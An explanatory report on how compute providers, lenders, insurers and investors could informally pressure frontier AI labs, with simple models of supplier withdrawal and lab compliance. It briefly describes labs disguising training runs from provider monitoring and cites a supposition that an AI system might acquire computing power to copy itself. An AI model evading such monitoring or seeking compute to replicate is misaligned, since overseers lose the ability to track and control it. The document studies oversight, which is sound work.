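# Informal financial and reputational pressure on frontier AI and its compute providers

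## Who supplies computing power to AI labs, and what informal pressure means

Informal financial and reputational pressure is an attempt to change what a company does, without a legal order, by acting through the firms it depends on or on its public reputation. In artificial intelligence, the companies of most interest are the frontier labs, which develop the most capable general AI models. They include OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes the Claude models), Google and Meta. A frontier lab needs an enormous amount of computing power, or "compute", and OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of theirs from other companies. Those companies rely in turn on lenders to finance construction, and on insurers, shareholders and customers. Each of these relationships gives someone outside the lab a possible way to influence it, though how well this works in practice is an open question.

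### What the computing power is for

A model is a very large set of numbers, which developers adjust through training. They pass text, images or other data through the model, measure how far the output is from the wanted result, change the numbers slightly to reduce the error, and repeat the process many times. A single chip would take too long to do this, so developers spread the calculations over thousands of specialised chips called AI accelerators. Running a finished model, known as inference, requires a new calculation for every request, so the bill rises with use. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), a study of how cloud companies could help governments enforce AI rules, described data centres with tens of thousands of accelerators for training and inference.

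Anthropic spent about $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Of that, $2.4 billion went on serving customers, and the outlet estimates that at least $5.9 billion went on training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude. Spending then rose to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter alone, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*.

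Anthropic manages its compute as one shared pool and does not disclose how it divides that pool. It has also built software that assigns work to different kinds of chips at different cloud companies, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026), which drew on the prospectus Anthropic published before selling shares to the public. If a supplier took away part of the pool, Anthropic would therefore decide whether its researchers or its customers got less compute, so the loss would not necessarily stop any training.

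### Three ways to obtain it

Heim and colleagues say AI developers often rent computing power because building a data centre takes a great deal of money up front. Developers rent from compute providers, companies that let out the chips and data centres on which labs train and run AI models. The largest cloud companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, are called hyperscalers, and Anthropic rents from all three. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases from a November filing. Most of that is Anthropic's compute commitments, long-term contracts under which a lab must pay for capacity.

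For years OpenAI relied on Microsoft for computing power. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, from the newsletter capefearadvisors, reports that about 81 per cent of OpenAI's cost of revenue in 2025, and close to half of its total costs of $34 billion, went to Microsoft. The figures come from a financial statement that the journalist Ed Zitron made public and the Financial Times verified; OpenAI has not published them in a stock-market filing. By October 2026 Microsoft was still OpenAI's main cloud partner but no longer had exclusive rights, according to Punto Informatico's *Nuovi modelli AI di OpenAI anche su Google Cloud*.

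A lab can instead rent from a neocloud, a newer and smaller cloud company that mainly rents out AI chips and usually borrows heavily to buy them. Anthropic's suppliers include two neoclouds, Nscale and Lambda, according to Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026). In August 2026 Anthropic added Volta, a start-up that had only just launched, on a six-year contract, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic signs a $10bn compute deal with a week-old cloud startup* (2026). OpenAI signed a similar six-year contract with TensorWave in November. *TensorWave OpenAI deal* (Dina, 2026) puts the capacity at 457 megawatts (the industry measures data centres by the electric power they draw).

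Anthropic says in its prospectus that customer demand consistently exceeds the compute available. This suggests that the Volta contract, with a supplier that has no track record, reflects a shortage of capacity rather than an abundance of suppliers. A threat to withdraw supply is more powerful when a lab cannot easily replace what it would lose.

Some labs rent from a direct competitor. SpaceX develops the Grok models through its AI unit, formerly the separate company xAI. In May 2026, it was training Grok 5 at its Colossus II site while renting capacity there and at the older Colossus site to Anthropic. Simon Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, quoted the passage about this arrangement from SpaceX's prospectus. Anthropic was to pay $1.25 billion a month, and either company could leave on 90 days' notice. The two have since expanded the arrangement to about $3.1 billion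 a month at full capacity, which Anthropic expects to reach in December 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*.

Google, Meta and SpaceX own data centres outright. Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute, estimated that Meta's Prometheus site in New Albany, Ohio, has construction costs of $18 billion and draws about 691 megawatts, as Jacobs reported in *A new map reveals the true scale of America's AI data center*. Anthropic is moving partly in this direction. Under a scheme it calls Anthropic Direct, partner companies find the land, power and buildings and then run the data centres, while Anthropic leases the capacity, as Forlini explained. This would make Anthropic less dependent on hyperscalers and more dependent on landlords and the companies that lease it equipment.

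Outsiders often cannot tell which arrangement applies to which building. PurePC's *Satelity zdemaskują ukryte fabryki AI* reports that some developers put projects in the names of shell companies or work under confidential cloud contracts, and that Epoch's researchers concede even a perfect analysis of a data centre may not reveal who uses it. A campaigner or investor who wants to press a particular lab's supplier must first find out who that supplier is. Anthropic's filings have made its suppliers much easier to identify.

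### Who pays and insures whom

The lab and its compute provider depend on companies that rarely appear in news about AI. In a simple case, the money moves as follows.

| Who pays | Whom | What for |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier lab | Compute provider | Use of chips, usually over several years |
| Compute provider | Data-centre developer | Rent for a building with power and cooling |
| Compute provider and developer | Banks and bond investors | Interest and repayment on loans for chips and construction |
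| Lab, provider and developer | Insurers | Cover for damage, interrupted business and claims by third parties |

The payments depend on one another. A lender wants a tenant who will pay rent for years, and the tenant can promise this only if a lab has promised to pay it. Lenders also normally want the building and the chips insured before they release money. An insurer's refusal can therefore hold up a loan, and without the loan a lab may never receive capacity it has ordered.

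Debt can also be tied more directly to a lab. *Anthropic's S-1*, from the investors' newsletter Augment, mentions a reported chip lease of about $36 billion that was in syndication, the process in which lead lenders pass parts of a large loan to other lenders. The report predates Anthropic's public prospectus, so it is weak evidence for the terms, but it illustrates that many institutions may end up with a stake in one lab's chips.

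Lambda's contract with Anthropic shows how a compute provider's problems can affect an AI lab. Lambda did not secure a site lease by the agreed date, so either company may now end the $34.9 billion contract. Neither has given notice, and Anthropic has said it does not currently intend to, according to TNOnline's *Anthropic amplia compromissos mínimos firmados com Microsoft e Google*. The article does not mention anyone pressuring Lambda, but a lender or landlord who wanted to would have had an opportunity.

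In August 2026 TensorWave agreed to lease up to 650 megawatts at a Texas campus from the developer Fermi. The chip maker AMD was to provide credit support, which makes a tenant's promise to pay more reliable. The two sides missed the deadline for completing the deal and the agreement lapsed, according to ServerNews' *OpenAI арендует у TensorWave 457 МВт ИИ-мощностей на базе AMD Instinct*. Shortly afterwards TensorWave announced its contract to supply OpenAI from several other data centres, and Fermi announced an agreement with an unnamed hyperscaler for 600 megawatts on the same campus. The hyperscaler has not yet signed a lease, and TensorWave's first capacity is not due until 2027. Even so, both companies found new partners within months, so a broken contract does not necessarily mean less computing power for anyone.

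### What counts as an informal lever

An informal lever is a way to press a firm through its suppliers, insurers, lenders, investors or public standing, without a sanction or other binding legal order. An intermediary is a firm that can influence another firm's conduct because it supplies something that firm needs. A cloud company uses an informal lever if it refuses to renew a lab's contract unless the lab accepts outside safety tests, as does an insurer that charges the lab more for refusing them. The contract between the two companies may be enforceable in court, but the lever is still informal because no public authority has told the intermediary to act and it breaks no law if it does nothing.

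Sanctions, export controls and statutory duties work differently, because a company that declines to cooperate risks a penalty from the state. In April 2022 the US Treasury imposed full blocking sanctions on Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, after which American companies needed official permission to deal with it. Export controls place similar restrictions on goods and technology, as with the American rules on selling Nvidia's advanced AI chips to China. A statutory duty requires a company to do something in the ordinary course of its business. Heim and colleagues cite the laws that require compute providers to detect and report child sexual abuse material.

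Informal pressure covers an unclear middle ground in which officials press private firms but issue no order. Global Network Initiative's *Diffuse and Informal Interventions in AI Development* gives examples that vary widely in force. The Biden administration obtained voluntary safety commitments from AI companies, and the British government under Rishi Sunak secured an agreement that its AI Safety Institute could test models before release. Officials can also threaten regulation or withhold benefits until a company gives in, a practice known as jawboning, which may be unlawful. Global Network Initiative's *Diffuse and Informal Interventions in AI Infrastructure* describes a milder case. After allegations that traders were moving restricted Nvidia chips through Singapore to China, a Singaporean minister said that his country had no legal obligation to enforce another state's export controls,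 but that companies there were expected to take them into account.

Informal pressure can't always be separated from the threat of legislation. A company that agrees to an official's polite request may be thinking of a law the official could propose next year. In the cases in later sections that involved officials, a change in a company's conduct is therefore poor evidence of what suppliers or investors could have achieved by themselves.

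### Pressure on compute providers and pressure through them

Pressure on a compute provider is meant to change the provider's own conduct, such as where it builds, how well it guards its chips, and which customers it accepts. If a bank makes a loan to a neocloud conditional on the neocloud checking who its customers are, and the neocloud starts checking, the pressure has worked, regardless of what any lab does afterwards.

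People can put pressure on a compute provider to influence the AI lab it supplies. Suppose large Microsoft shareholders wanted outside safety tests at OpenAI. They would have to persuade Microsoft to make the tests a condition of supplying computing power. Microsoft would then have to get OpenAI to accept, and either company could refuse.

A provider may have good reason to refuse to cut off an AI lab. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have all invested in Anthropic, and they sell access to Claude through their own clouds for a fee. Those sales brought in 48 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*. If one of the three cut Anthropic off, it would lose a customer and a popular product, and would damage its own investment. But they also compete with Anthropic, and might welcome an excuse to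 keep scarce chips for their own models. If one of them restricted Anthropic's supply "for safety", an outsider would have trouble telling whether the motive was safety or competition.

Compute suppliers that own shares in an AI lab may have less say than the size of their holdings suggests. In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic describes a class of non-voting shares held primarily by strategic business partners, and a special share that gives the founders' company 50.1 per cent of the votes on general matters. For suppliers that hold the non-voting shares, the compute contract is a more promising means of pressure than the shares.

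Outside providers cannot be used to put pressure on a lab over computing power that the lab owns. Meta has no outside provider for the chips at Prometheus, so pressure over them has to come through its lenders, insurers, shareholders, staff and customers. Google is both a compute provider to Anthropic and a frontier lab, so pressure on Google can count as pressure on a provider or on a lab, depending on whether it concerns what Google rents out or what it builds.

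### How to judge whether pressure worked

Public statements are a poor guide to how companies respond to pressure. On 19 November 2026, when Anthropic's shares began trading, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to take as long as necessary to train and release models and added, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure." Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reported the promise. It was a statement of intention, and companies' announcements that they are complying with a demand are often no more than that. Three questions about what firms actually did apply to every case that follows.

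A lab changes its conduct when it delays a training run, withholds a model, or lets in outside testers it had kept out. A compute provider does so when it drops a customer, rewrites its terms and enforces them, or abandons a site. A new policy document or a fall in the share price does not count as a change in conduct unless an action of this kind follows.

The hardest question to answer is usually whether the company would have changed without the pressure. Amodei had already called in September 2026 for AI companies to slow the pace of improvement, as Observer noted. If an insurer now demanded a slower pace and Anthropic slowed down, the demand might have made no difference. It helps to know the order of events, what managers wrote to one another at the time, how a similar company behaved without pressure, and whether a regulator was threatening action in the same weeks.

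Informal pressure may produce a change that does not last. A lab that loses one supplier may find another, which can undo the effect while the original supplier still counts its withdrawal as a success. How long a change must last depends on its purpose. Delaying a release by a month may be enough if the lab uses the time to repair a dangerous fault. A safety condition in a compute contract has to survive the contract's renewal, and it achieves little if the lab can buy the same capacity elsewhere without that condition.

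## What makes a supplier act, and when its withdrawal hurts

A threat to cut off a lab's computing power works only if the lab believes it and stands to lose enough. The supplier has to decide whether to give up a customer, and the lab whether to give in. Legal scholars have studied the supplier's decision since the 1980s, mostly by looking at accountants, lawyers and banks. Some simple algebra connects their findings to the lab's decision.

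### Gatekeepers and regulatory intermediaries

In *Gatekeepers* (1986), the legal scholar Reinier Kraakman asked when the law should hold people responsible for misconduct they did not commit but could have prevented. He was interested in private parties who can disrupt misconduct by withholding their cooperation, such as an accountant who refuses to approve false accounts.

Kraakman set four conditions for imposing such a duty, which Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, quotes in full:

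- Practicable penalties cannot deter the misconduct, and it is serious.
- Private parties have too little reason of their own to stop it.
- Gatekeepers can and will prevent it reliably, "regardless of the preferences and market alternatives of wrongdoers".
- Legal rules can induce gatekeepers to detect it at reasonable cost.

Kraakman also counted the costs to innocent third parties, since a gatekeeper's new duties can sour its dealings with everyone else.

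Kraakman was writing about legal duties, and informal pressure creates none. Where private incentives are too weak, he looked to the law to strengthen them. A campaigner or investor has to strengthen them in other ways, such as threatening to take business elsewhere. But the point about market alternatives applies just as much without a law, because a refusal achieves little if the client can hire someone else.

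*Theorizing Regulatory Intermediaries* (Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal, 2017) describes regulation as a relationship between a regulator, a target and an intermediary between them. The regulator can be a private body such as the Marine Stewardship Council, which sets voluntary standards for fisheries and relies on independent auditors to check that fisheries meet them. Investors who press a lab through its cloud company have a role similar to the regulator's, with the cloud company as the intermediary.

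According to Abbott and colleagues, a good intermediary has the practical means to do the job (including access to the target), expertise, independence and legitimacy. They warn that an intermediary may be too responsive to a target that pays it, especially if the target can shop around for another intermediary. Independence is therefore the obvious difficulty for a cloud company, since a lab pays its compute provider and can often switch to a different one.

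Heim and colleagues applied this theory to compute providers. They argued that providers could secure AI systems, keep records, verify what customers do and restrict access for those who break the rules. They compared providers to airlines, which must refuse boarding in certain cases, and to banks, which must check their customers' identities. In both industries the law also binds competitors, so a passenger whom one airline turns away for a legal reason should not be able to board with another. A cloud company that restricts a customer without such a law may lose that customer to a competitor.

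### When a supplier withdraws

Suppose that campaigners want a compute provider to drop a customer. If the provider cares only about money, it will withdraw only if

R + D > P + B

where:

- R is the profit it expects to lose if it keeps the customer, because other customers and staff leave;
- D is its expected liability, meaning the chance of a successful legal claim multiplied by the likely cost;
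- P is the profit it gives up by withdrawing, after subtracting what it can earn by renting the same chips to someone else;
- B is the cost of breaking the contract, including damages and legal fees.

R and D include only losses that withdrawal would avoid. If the provider would be sued anyway over something that has already happened, the expected cost of that lawsuit gives it no reason to withdraw.

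Research on other gatekeepers suggests that P is often the main obstacle. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Tuch, 2017) lists gatekeepers' financial dependence on the clients they are supposed to monitor as a known flaw of gatekeeper liability. Compute providers have a further problem. *A framework for identifying Internet information gatekeepers* (Laidlaw, 2010) points out that gatekeepers usually do not benefit from the misconduct they could prevent. This is part of what makes them useful, but when campaigners want a compute provider to stop a large training run, the provider is earning money from that run.

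Reputation is supposed to offset this. An auditor with many clients should not want to ruin its name for one of them. Coffee's *Understanding Enron* treats the collapse of the American energy company Enron as a model case of when relying on reputation may not be justified. *Intermediaries Revisited* notes that even the most established certifiers have faced repeated allegations of laxity and self-dealing, and that credit rating agencies failed to assess risks properly in the 2008 financial crisis. R could be even smaller for a cloud company than for these firms, because it sells computing power rather than its good name, and its customers may care much less about whom else it serves.

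Liability may add little to a supplier's incentive to act. *Compliance Gatekeepers* (Eckstein and Shapira, 2024) found that the outside advisers companies hire to help them obey the law rarely face lawsuits, even after enormous failures, because courts make such claims very hard to bring. It also found that market discipline did little to make up for the lack of lawsuits.

A supplier may even increase its liability by inspecting its customers' work too closely. Zittrain recounts two American libel cases against early online services. In 1991 a court cleared CompuServe over a newsletter because it found the company had no reason to know what the newsletter contained. In 1995 another court held Prodigy to the stricter standard of a publisher because it screened its users' messages. The court acknowledged that Prodigy might screen less to avoid liability. Congress later overrode that decision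 by statute, but a cloud company without similar protection could reasonably worry that inspecting a lab's safety work would make it partly responsible for the results.

The following example uses invented numbers. A provider expects to lose $60 million if it resists a campaign, whether the campaign is about a small customer or a frontier lab. Assume for now that nobody else would rent the chips.

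| Invented figures, in $ million | Small customer | Frontier lab |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from keeping the customer (R + D) | 60 | 60 |
| Profit given up (P) | 8 | 2,000 |
| Cost of breaking the contract (B) | 2 | 400 |
| Gain or loss from withdrawing | +50 | −2,340 |

The provider drops the small customer and keeps the lab. It would drop the lab only if the expected loss were more than 40 times larger. Using the same $60 million for both is a simplification, since a campaign over a frontier lab would probably attract more attention than one over a small firm. But for the provider to drop the lab, the damage would have to grow roughly as fast as the profit, and there is no obvious reason why it should.

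A shortage of chips changes this calculation. Suppose the contract allowed the provider to leave for free, and new customers replaced 95 per cent of the profit it earned from the lab. P would fall to $100 million, which is still too high for the provider to withdraw. It would withdraw only if it could replace more than 97 per cent. That could happen when other customers are waiting for the same chips, although a provider that designed a data centre around one lab might take a long time to refill it.

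### When the lab gives in

The lab compares the cost of complying with the expected cost of refusing. It complies only if

q × s × m × v > C

where q is the lab's estimate of the chance that the supplier will withdraw if it refuses, s is the share of its computing power it would lose, m is the number of months it would need to replace that share, v is the value of one month of its full supply, and C is the cost of complying.

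Continuing with invented numbers, suppose the lab gets half its computing power from this provider, would need six months to replace it, and values a month of full supply at $1 billion. Being cut off would cost the lab 0.5 × 6 × $1 billion, or $3 billion. The provider demands outside safety tests, which would cost the lab $300 million, mainly by delaying a release. The lab should comply if it thinks the chance of withdrawal if it refuses is above 10 per cent, because 10 per cent of $3 billion is $300 million.

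But the lab can also estimate that the provider would lose over $2 billion by leaving, so it might put the chance of that at 4 per cent. The lab's expected loss is then $120 million, so it refuses.

The small customer faces a more believable threat. Suppose it rents all its computing power from the same provider, would need a month to move, and values a month's supply at $4 million. If it thinks it has an 80 per cent chance of losing that supply by refusing a demand, its expected loss from refusing is $3.2 million, so it would accept a demand that costs $1 million. The pressure would work, but the company has little influence over frontier AI.

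The terms in the supplier's calculation are added together, so a very large reputational loss can make up for a negligible risk of liability. The lab's expected loss is instead a product, so it falls to zero if the lab can replace the supply immediately or is sure that the supplier is bluffing, whatever the other factors are.

### How a second supplier weakens the threat

Suppose a second provider could replace the lost computing power in two months instead of six. A cut-off would then cost the lab $1 billion, and the lab would comply only if it thought the chance of a cut-off was above 30 per cent. If the second provider could also cover half the gap from the first day, the cost would fall to $500 million and the threshold would rise to 60 per cent. If it could replace all the lost computing power within about 18 days, the cost would be at most $300 million, and complying would not be worthwhile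 even if a cut-off were certain.

This leaves out the higher price the second provider may charge in a shortage. An extra $10 million a month for two years would add $240 million to the lab's loss. The lab would then have reason to comply if it thought the chance of withdrawal was above about 56 per cent, even if it could replace the supplier in 18 days. A supplier may therefore keep some influence over a lab that can replace it quickly but only at a higher price.

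The second provider has no contract to break and gains a customer, so it will want the lab's business unless it lacks the chips or expects liability or damage to its reputation to outweigh the profit. The first provider may not mind if the second takes the lab, since gatekeepers may care more about escaping liability than about preventing wrongdoing, as Tuch notes.

Adding suppliers weakens a threat to withdraw when they offer the same service, but not when the lab needs all of them. *Multiple Gatekeepers* criticises earlier writers for assuming that a single gatekeeper oversees a transaction, when lawyers, investment bankers and accountants often act on the same one and depend on each other. A company may need all of them to complete a deal, so a refusal by any one can delay it. Two cloud companies offer much the same service, so a lab can use whichever is willing. An insurer and a cloud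 company are more like the lawyer and the accountant, because neither can replace the other.

Customers sometimes find a way to do without an intermediary. In 2005 the US Supreme Court ruled against Grokster, a company that distributed file-sharing software. The ruling had no practical effect on the spread of such software, according to Zittrain, and the newest programs often worked without a central website or service that anyone could shut down.

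*Beyond Training* (2026) reports a similar argument about AI from one author, Alexander. Developers of open-weight models publish the models' underlying numbers, so that others can run them on their own machines. Alexander argues that highly capable open-weight models make control through computing power partly obsolete, because people can run them without going through a few large cloud companies. This objection is stronger against controlling the use of existing models than against controlling the training of new ones, which still takes a vast number of chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes limits that are more relevant to training. It notes that cloud companies already suspend accounts and restrict access to chips, but that customers can move to providers in less regulated countries or run their own chips.

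### The conditions for an effective threat

The two inequalities lead to six conditions.

1. The supplier can see the conduct. If it cannot tell whether a lab has done what it asked, it cannot make the supply depend on it. Kraakman's requirement that gatekeepers detect misconduct at reasonable cost is the same idea.
2. The supplier has a contractual right to act. Without one, B may be enormous. *The New Gatekeepers*, which examines companies that act as enforcers for the state, says that firms must reserve in their contracts the right to inspect third parties, and must pressure or punish those who break the rules.
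3. The supplier can bear the cost. For a hyperscaler with many kinds of customers, losing one lab may be a bad year. For a neocloud with large debts and one main tenant, it may mean bankruptcy.
4. The supplier is hard to replace. It provides a large share of what the lab needs, and moving the work elsewhere takes months.
5. The demand is clear and checkable. The lab must know what will satisfy the supplier, and be able to prove that it has done it.
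6. Other suppliers do not step in. This depends on their willingness as well as their spare capacity, since a competitor may have plenty of chips and still not want the controversy.

The demand must be clear because a lab gains from complying only to the extent that compliance makes withdrawal less likely, which the simple formula leaves out. Suppose the lab in the example thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of a cut-off if it refuses, but still an 8 per cent chance if it complies, because the provider has asked only for "responsible development" and may never be satisfied. Complying then reduces the risk by two percentage points, which is worth $60 million to the lab, so it would not spend $300 million to comply.

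Few situations will fully meet all six conditions, but strength in one can make up for weakness in another. A contract that either side can end on short notice, such as the one between SpaceX and Anthropic on the terms published in May 2026, costs little to end. SpaceX would still lose a very large income unless it used the chips for its own models or found another customer.

### Where the model may mislead

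Some suppliers act on principle, and their managers may refuse a customer whose work they think is wrong, even if this loses money. The formula can include this as a term M, the amount they are willing to sacrifice for their principles, so that the supplier withdraws if R + D + M > P + B. But a large enough M can explain any withdrawal after the event, so the formula is useful only with separate evidence of M, such as a record of turning down profitable work when nobody was campaigning.

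Abbott and colleagues stress in *Enriching the RIT framework* that intermediaries pursue many different goals and that it matters who selects them. Labs choose their own compute providers, so a lab that expects objections to its work has a reason to avoid those with strong principles, or to limit how much of its computing power any one of them supplies. Principled providers may therefore have little influence over the labs that concern them most.

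Threats can also succeed without being carried out. If a lab gives in, outsiders see no cut-off, so a count of actual cut-offs misses some successes and includes many threats that failed. The public record is therefore a biased guide to how well threats work, but this doesn't justify assuming many secret successes. Showing that a particular threat changed a decision would require letters, contract drafts or testimony.

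A threat may work even if the supplier would rather not carry it out. The lab in the example would give in if it saw even a 10 per cent chance of withdrawal, and it cannot know exactly how much the provider fears for its reputation. The provider can raise that chance by announcing its demand publicly, because backing down would then be embarrassing. This is risky because the lab may still refuse, and the provider would then have to withdraw or be embarrassed.

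Suppliers can also delay new capacity, raise the price or decline to renew, and threatening one of these milder steps can work where a threat to leave would fail. The model leaves them out because it allows only complete withdrawal or none. Suppose the $2 billion profit in the example comes in evenly over a five-year contract. The provider has planned, but not yet promised, an expansion equal to a tenth of the lab's total supply, and it delays this by four months. The delay costs the provider about $27 million, well below the $60 million it expects to lose if it does nothing. It costs the lab up to $400 million, more than the $300 million cost of complying. If the delay would satisfy the campaigners, the provider has a reason to impose it, and the lab has a reason to give in if it thinks the delay is more than 75 per cent likely.

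The $400 million figure is probably too high, however. Under the formula, a lab that loses a tenth of its computing power loses a tenth of its value, but the lab would cut its least important work first, as Anthropic's shared pool of computing power would allow. If the lab lost half its supply, though, six months of disruption could cost more than the formula's estimate, because the lab might have to abandon a training run or turn away customers who would never return.

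Threatening a lab can also reduce a supplier's leverage over it. The lab may expect that giving in would lead to further demands, which makes it more reluctant to comply the first time. Whether or not it complies, it now knows the supplier is a risk, and it can spend the following year signing contracts with other suppliers and adapting its software to their chips. The first supplier's next threat will then cover a smaller share of the lab's computing power, which the lab will be able to replace in fewer months.

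## What a cloud provider can see, demand and switch off

Compute providers already know a good deal about how much computing a lab does, but they know much less about how careful the lab is. The published terms of the largest contracts also give providers few obvious grounds to withdraw over safety concerns.

### What the records reveal

A cloud provider knows how many chips a lab rents and for how many hours, because it charges for them. It also has basic technical data on how its hardware is running. Heim and colleagues argue that this information is probably enough for providers to develop ways to recognise when a customer is training a frontier model and estimate how much computing the training has used.

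The estimate is a multiplication. As Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, point out, a provider that bills by the chip-hour (one chip running for one hour) can convert its bills into a total number of calculations:

total operations = chips × seconds × top speed of each chip × share of that speed actually used

Suppose a lab rents 100,000 chips for 90 days, and each can do at most 1,000 trillion operations a second. The bill shows 216 million chip-hours. At full speed throughout, the chips would have done about 7.8 × 10²⁶ operations. But chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another, and if they averaged 40 per cent of full speed, the total was about 3.1 × 10²⁶. If a contract required extra safety tests above 5 × 10²⁶ operations, the provider would need data on the chips' average speed, as well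 as the bill, to tell whether the lab had exceeded that threshold.

Network traffic helps distinguish training from inference. In training, thousands of chips constantly exchange results to update the same model, which produces heavy, regular traffic inside the data centre for weeks. Chips running inference for customers exchange more data with the outside world, in amounts that rise and fall with demand. The two patterns overlap in reinforcement learning, a form of training in which the model produces many answers and the developer adjusts it according to how good they are. Producing those answers is inference, so part of a training run can look like serving customers. A lab could also disguise a run on purpose, and Heim and colleagues list robustness to evasion among the remaining problems.

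A cloud provider mostly can't see the contents of a lab's work. Heim and colleagues say that a provider can't currently verify what kind of data a lab trained on, or whether it ran a particular safety test, without direct access to the lab's code and data. Labs have strong commercial reasons to refuse that access, and they can encrypt what they store and send.

Confidential computing also protects data while a chip is processing it. Heim and colleagues hope that, with more research, it could let customers prove facts about their work without revealing the rest. For example, the hardware might issue a signed record that a certain test had run on a certain model, and the provider could check the signature without seeing the model's answers. The provider would still not know whether the test was any good or whether the lab acted on a bad result.

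What a provider can see limits which demands it can check by itself. It could enforce a rule that a lab must announce any training run above a certain size on the provider's chips. If it instead required outside testers to examine every new model before release, it might see training stop and customer traffic start, but it would have to ask someone whether the testers had been given access.

When a lab rents from several providers, each sees only part of its computing. If the lab in the example divided its 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations equally between two providers, each would count about 1.6 × 10²⁶ and might think the run was half its real size. Egan and Heim say providers would have to work with one another and with the government to prevent evasion, and want the government to publish guidance on what competitors may tell each other without breaking antitrust law.

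A lab has a reason to resist letting its suppliers see more, since some of them sell competing models. According to Hindustan Times, Anthropic warned investors that its cloud partners have "visibility into our pricing and commercial terms" and could favour their own AI models. If Google asked Anthropic for details of a training run to check that it was safe, those details could also help the people training Google's models.

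### Proposals for customer checks

Heim and colleagues proposed four roles for compute providers, some of which would require much more of them than others. Providers would secure systems against model theft and keep high-level records of who used how much computing, which investigators could consult after an accident. They would also verify some of what customers say about their systems. To enforce rules, they might refuse to run a model whose developer lacked a required licence, or disable an AI system that was spreading like a computer worm.

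A provider acting without a government could carry out some of this plan, such as protecting models and keeping records. But it couldn't refuse a developer for lacking a licence if no licence exists, so it would have to write its own standard and persuade customers to accept it.

Egan and Heim proposed that the US government require compute providers to run know-your-customer checks, like those banks run, on customers who use more than a set amount of computing power. Providers would collect information about these customers, look for signs of fraud, keep records, and report to the government anyone who matched an official "high-risk" profile. When they wrote, US rules did not require cloud companies to verify a customer's identity before renting out advanced AI chips, although Microsoft had suggested such a scheme.

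Their case rested partly on how easily a provider can withdraw rented computing. It can restrict or shut off a cloud account at any time, whereas a chipmaker cannot recall a chip that has left the country. They also suggested that the customer might be an AI system trying to acquire more computing power, perhaps to copy itself. An identity check would at least establish that a person or company stood behind the account.

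The US government took up part of the idea in Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023. Heim and colleagues describe it as requiring providers to identify foreign customers and to report when those customers trained highly capable models. They wanted to extend record-keeping to domestic customers and add verification and enforcement. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Providers can still check their customers voluntarily, and lenders or shareholders can still ask them to.

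Identity checks would do little to change how the best-known labs behave. Amazon, for example, already knows that Anthropic is its customer. Checks would be more useful against a developer that hides behind a shell company or splits a large run across several accounts. They would also leave a gap where a company uses its own chips, since it would be both provider and customer. Heim and colleagues say an AI company should not be able to escape the scheme by calling its use internal, but it is hard to see who would enforce that without a law.

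### What the contract allows

A provider that learns something worrying also needs the right to act on it. That right might come from an acceptable-use policy, which lists what customers may not do with a cloud service, or from a contract the two companies negotiated. Rules against misuse are a poor substitute for a safety condition, because a lab that trains a powerful model and skips the safety tests has not necessarily used the chips for anything forbidden. To make the tests a condition of supply, the provider needs the lab to promise to carry them out.

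Anthropic's contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft are mostly non-cancellable unless a serious breach goes uncorrected, according to Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026), which cites the trade publication Data Center Dynamics. Anthropic must pay even for capacity it does not use. Its commitment to Google runs through 2033 and the one to Amazon through 2036, so campaigners could wait a decade for these contracts to expire.

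The exception for uncorrected breaches could be useful if the contract contained a safety promise. Suppose Anthropic had promised Google to admit outside testers and then refused. Before Google could leave the contract, it would have to point out the breach and give Anthropic time to correct it. Anthropic might well let the testers in during that time, which is what the people behind the demand wanted. But Anthropic could also argue that a missed safety test is not a serious breach of a contract to rent chips, so the contract would have to state that it is.

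A provider can also ask for new terms before a contract ends, especially if the lab wants something from it. Anthropic signed and amended several agreements with SpaceX between May and October 2026, and each negotiation was a chance for SpaceX to ask for a safety condition in exchange for more chips. A provider that has sold all its capacity on fixed terms until the 2030s has much less to offer.

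### SpaceX's claim that it could take the chips back

SpaceX is the only one of Anthropic's suppliers whose chief executive has publicly claimed a right to withdraw computing power if the lab's AI does harm.

On 6 May 2026 Anthropic announced that it would use all of Colossus 1, SpaceX's data centre in Memphis, which has more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. It gave no price, length or exit terms. In February SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, had called Anthropic's AI "misanthropic and evil" (IBTimes UK, *'Misanthropic and Evil'*). He now wrote that he had spent much of the previous week with senior Anthropic staff and that none of them had set off his "evil detector" (Morningstar, *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*).

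Musk then said SpaceX would supply compute to AI companies that took the right steps to ensure their systems were good for humanity. He added that SpaceX reserved the right to "reclaim the compute if their AI engages in actions that harm humanity". Willison (2026) quotes the posts in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, comments that Musk himself would presumably decide what counted as harm, and calls this a new supply risk for Anthropic.

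It is doubtful that the contract gives SpaceX any such right. *Elon Musk called Anthropic 'evil' 3 months ago* (Roytburg, 2026) found no such clause in the official announcement and reported that it was unclear whether the contract contained one. SpaceX later told the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) why it thought it did not have to publish the agreements. The newsletter article *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) quotes each company's description of the agreements in its prospectus. The descriptions cover the price, the term and either side's right to leave on 90 days' notice, but do not mention harm to humanity. This omission is evidence against a special right, but not proof, because a prospectus summary can leave out clauses.

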